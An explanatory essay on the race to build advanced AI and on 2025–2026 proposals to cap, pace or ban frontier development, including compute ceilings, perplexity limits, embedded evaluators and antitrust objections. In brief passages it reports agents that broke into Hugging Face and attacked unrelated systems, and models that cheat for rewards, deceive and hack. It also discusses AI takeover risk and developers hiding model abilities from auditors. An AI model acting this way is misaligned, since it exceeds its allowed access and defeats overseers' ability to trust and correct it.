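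Like Gan's model, this one assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. If progress on safety depends on more capable systems, the firms would have to pause for longer. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they may race when the public would want them to pause.

### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Governments may race for security instead of profit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. They argue that racing is a mistake even for a purely self-interested country.

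They begin with the danger to the winner, listing five possible catastrophes: AI systems seizing power, people misusing AGI, a war to stop a rival from building it, a collapse caused by rapid disruption, and a gradual transfer of control to machines. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Making AI systems act as intended would remove only the first danger, leaving a risk of about 19%.

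The advocates argue that safety research needs more capable AI, which is a good reply about the first danger. But better AI cannot do much to speed up a treaty or calm a nuclear crisis. Racing also makes some safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate. A country falling behind could sabotage the leader's data centers as well as steal its model. Advocates can answer that self-improving AI might give the leader a huge lead before that happens. But very rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and it could not then use them to dominate others.

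The next step in the argument is that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. The best objection is that some rivals will race regardless. Holding back against such a rival is the worst option in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own table, and they take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race.

They consider such certainty unrealistic. They also argue that no true race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, researchers moving between countries and the open release of many models. That evidence is weaker now that companies are spending so much more. A government that wanted to show restraint would have to slow its companies as well as its own projects.

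Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries have alternatives to racing. One is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. This might give countries more time, but it could lead to missile strikes on a suspected data center. They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties. Large data centers would make these agreements easier to verify. Advocates of racing can reply that better algorithms will eventually let a country build dangerous systems in smaller, hidden facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is a problem for inspectors.

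Their payoff table depends heavily on these alternatives. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, then cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because domination is doubtful. Whatever the rival does, racing is still at least as good as holding back. The game becomes an assurance game only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

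Someone who expects little from cooperation could therefore accept those two cuts and still favor racing. But the table leaves out the danger a country creates for itself by racing alone. Counting that danger could make this an assurance game even if cooperation brought no extra benefit.

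## Proposals to limit or slow frontier AI

An agreement to restrain AI development works only if everyone can tell what counts as restraint, and the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 define it differently. Some would limit the computing power used to develop a model. Others would limit how capable a model may become or how quickly developers may improve it. Existing rules mostly require a minimum of safety work, and a bill in the US Congress would ban the most advanced systems.

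| Proposal | What it limits | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre's ceilings | Computing power for training and running a model | All developers, under national laws and treaties | Not adopted |
| OpenAI's shared limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | Companies that agree | Proposed, with no first limit |
| Dario Amodei's pacing plan | How fast AI improves | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries | Anthropic has admitted outside evaluators; the rest is a proposal |
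| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nothing; it sets minimum controls and audits | Six companies | Signed September 29, voluntary |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Nothing; they set minimum safety and reporting duties | Large frontier developers | California's in force, the others from January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems close to it | Developers in the United States | Introduced in September, not passed |

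### Ceilings on computing power

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that nobody train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The training limit is about 50 times the estimated number of operations used to train GPT-4. Reaching the running limit would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. Governments would set both limits in law and agree on them internationally. Manufacturers could enforce the limits by building chips that work only with regularly renewed permission.

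Computing power is easier to inspect than most of what goes into a model. Few companies make the chips, and a large data center uses as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips at a site and compare its power use with the work its owner reports. They would have more trouble telling what the chips are doing, since the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. To catch this, inspectors would need records that companies and governments regard as secret.

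Under a computing ceiling, developers would put more effort into better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would produce a model that takes 36 times as much computing to train today. The ceiling would therefore have to fall over time to hold capability steady.

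The ceiling would also do little to hold down spending. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run at the ceiling would cost about $1.4 billion, a tiny fraction of what technology companies are investing in data centers in 2026. Developers could spend the rest on experiments, more models below the ceiling, or serving customers.

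### OpenAI's limits on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting AI capability itself. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) describes the first proposal, made by Jakub Pachocki. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal would let AI exceed human ability only up to an agreed limit, which could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

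The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

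perplexity = [1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)]^(1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two correct tokens, their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. The model is as uncertain as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. The loss, which researchers often use instead, is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

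OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. This modest-looking change separates an early chatbot from a system that can do original mathematics.

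Perplexity has an advantage over a computing ceiling because it also captures better algorithms, as long as they improve pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers it to computing power for this reason. The article also quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. That knowledge could make the race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the figures would help most if the companies also agreed on a limit.

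### What a perplexity limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to using loss as a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and because the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

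OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief, but Anthropic's capability index scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. o1's higher score came from training after pretraining, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o1 too.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year under a cap would bring about six months' worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. A real cap could slow progress less than this estimate suggests, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into the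 later stages.

Kaplan worries that this shift may be more dangerous than the progress it replaces. Models trained with rewards already learn to cheat to get them, so the cap could slow AI down but make each new model harder to trust.

To game the measure, a developer near the limit would, unusually, have to make its model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to uncover abilities the company had hidden.

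Honest companies could disagree about the number too. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20, but one company's software divides it into 25 tokens and the other's into 20. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test. It is harder when a company changes what it trains the model to predict and nobody can say for certain whether it is gaming the measure or doing research.

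They also worry that developers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the cap was in place, then apply them all at once when it was lifted or broken. If those methods made training six times as efficient over a year, the next large run would bring most of a year's delayed improvement in one step. Spies could steal the methods in the meantime. Limiting research on algorithms would reduce this buildup, but inspectors would find it harder to track ideas than chips.

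Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think some delay is better than none, and that companies could extend the standard to later stages of training once it exists. They doubt the cap would be enough alone, because reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might already be able to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

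### Limits on pace

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers slow down and verify that others had done the same. A statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July, signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to attack systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

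The plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but developers would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would have to confirm it.

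Evaluators inside a company could see things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as an undeclared training run or a safety team that managers had overruled. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons. How well the evaluators can do this job depends on who chooses and pays them, and whether they can publish what they find. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. But with no speed limit in force, they can so far verify only Anthropic's own safety practices and promises.

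In that second essay, published in November, Amodei proposes a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development.

Each form of speed limit on AI development would shift effort elsewhere. If the law required a minimum interval between releases, developers would keep improving the models they use internally. A minimum interval between training runs would encourage larger runs and better tools for existing models. If people had to review all AI research done by machines, companies would have an incentive to shorten the reviews. Evaluators with broad access could spot some of these shifts, which is a reason to have them in place before the limit takes effect.

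### Minimum safety standards

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers six American companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump, as did Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls on each model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including safeguards against hacking.
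- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

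The layers are better suited to checking whether a company's controls work than whether they are strict enough. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company follows a rule perfectly even if the rule is weak. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill this gap. Amodei's evaluators would go further by examining how companies train their models.

State laws have more force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds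 annual independent audits from 2028.

A $1 million fine means little to a company that raised $107 billion on the stock market, so bad publicity and later lawsuits will probably deter violations more. The reports still matter, because a government can't set a sensible threshold for any future limit without knowing what is going wrong.

Gan expects the accord to slow the race very little, because developers can respond to each new safety requirement by spending more on speed. Companies may also put their effort into paperwork that satisfies an auditor. But a developer that already tests carefully loses less to careless rivals when everyone has to meet the same standard.

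### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

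How well a ban works depends heavily on its definitions. If the list of precursor traits is too broad, it will cover useful products that people already have. If it is too narrow, developers will build systems that fall just outside it and combine them to do what a single banned system would have done. Some developers would move their research abroad. Casar's narrower ban would have to separate AI that improves AI from ordinary programming, at a time when AI already writes most of the code at leading developers.

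### Which proposals would change the race

Safety standards make the race less dangerous without changing the winner's reward. A ceiling on capability would reduce that reward, because the leader could gain only a few months' advantage before others reached the same level. An effective ban would remove the largest reward, including the chance of a lasting lead through self-improving AI. If developers believed that such a ceiling or ban would last, they would have much less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

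A temporary limit could instead produce a race to be ready when it rises. The effect on safety work would depend on how developers earn permission to go further. If each developer could exceed the limit once it had proved its own safeguards, the first to solve the safety problem would take the lead, and rivalry would speed up safety work. If the limit rose for everyone at once, each developer could leave the expensive safety research to the others. OpenAI's proposal is compatible with either rule.

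None of these proposals caps total spending. Companies could obey them all and still build too many data centers, bid up the price of memory and duplicate one another's secret experiments. A ceiling would make some of that spending pointless and so might reduce it, but people mainly worried about waste would need another remedy, such as a tax.

### Is restraint a cartel?

The writer Cory Doctorow objects that an agreement among rivals to hold back may be a cartel that protects the companies already on top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly concerned that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for the race to slow down when his company was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself.

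How much a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, followers could catch up while the leader waited, and customers would soon have several equally good models to choose from. This would hurt Anthropic more than anyone. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would keep them in the same order, and so would a cap on spending, since the leaders have already built their data centers. Expensive audits would burden small companies most, a problem New York's law avoids by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

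Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreements about research are risky too. In 1969, American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for limiting competition over cleaner diesel engines.

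Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can still legally slow down alone, and rivals can jointly ask Congress for a limit that binds them all. Congress can also exempt a specific agreement. A public limit would also address part of Karpf's objection, because elected officials would decide how strict it should be and companies could not quietly add an agreement on prices.

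In an essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is the best argument for keeping any agreement narrow. Companies that agreed on a capability ceiling could preserve much of the benefit of competition by continuing to compete on price, reliability and safety.

### Rivals abroad

If a limit applied only to American companies and held them at a fixed level, Chinese developers, who are already close behind, might reach that level within a few months.

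Chinese developers would find it harder to pass American companies than to catch up with them. They rely partly on copying and would have nothing to copy once they were in front, and they also have fewer advanced chips. These disadvantages would give American companies some time to slow down, although nobody knows how much.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. These aims are in tension because the export controls that give American developers room to slow down also give China a reason to see any limit as an attempt to keep it behind, much as Japanese officers saw the naval treaty. China would find it easier to accept a ceiling on capability that it could reach than a rule that froze the present ranking.

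Governments could start with a smaller measure than a limit on training, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has taken steps to set up with China. A hotline wouldn't restrict AI development, but it would give each government some practice in judging whether the other reports honestly. A limit on training would require much more, such as chip counts and inspections of large data centers, and even then neither government could fully rule out a hidden site.

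### The cost of waiting

A slowdown could also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a slowdown postponed such cures by a year, people would die whom the cures could have saved.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose a new generation of models would bring society $600 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. That is 6% of the danger if the chance would otherwise be 10%, but 60% of it if the chance would otherwise be 1%.

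A slowdown would also have to lead to better safeguards. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the behavior researchers now need to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly. This answers the argument that safety research needs more capable systems, at least for the dangers current models already show, but it is less convincing for dangers that will appear only in later models.
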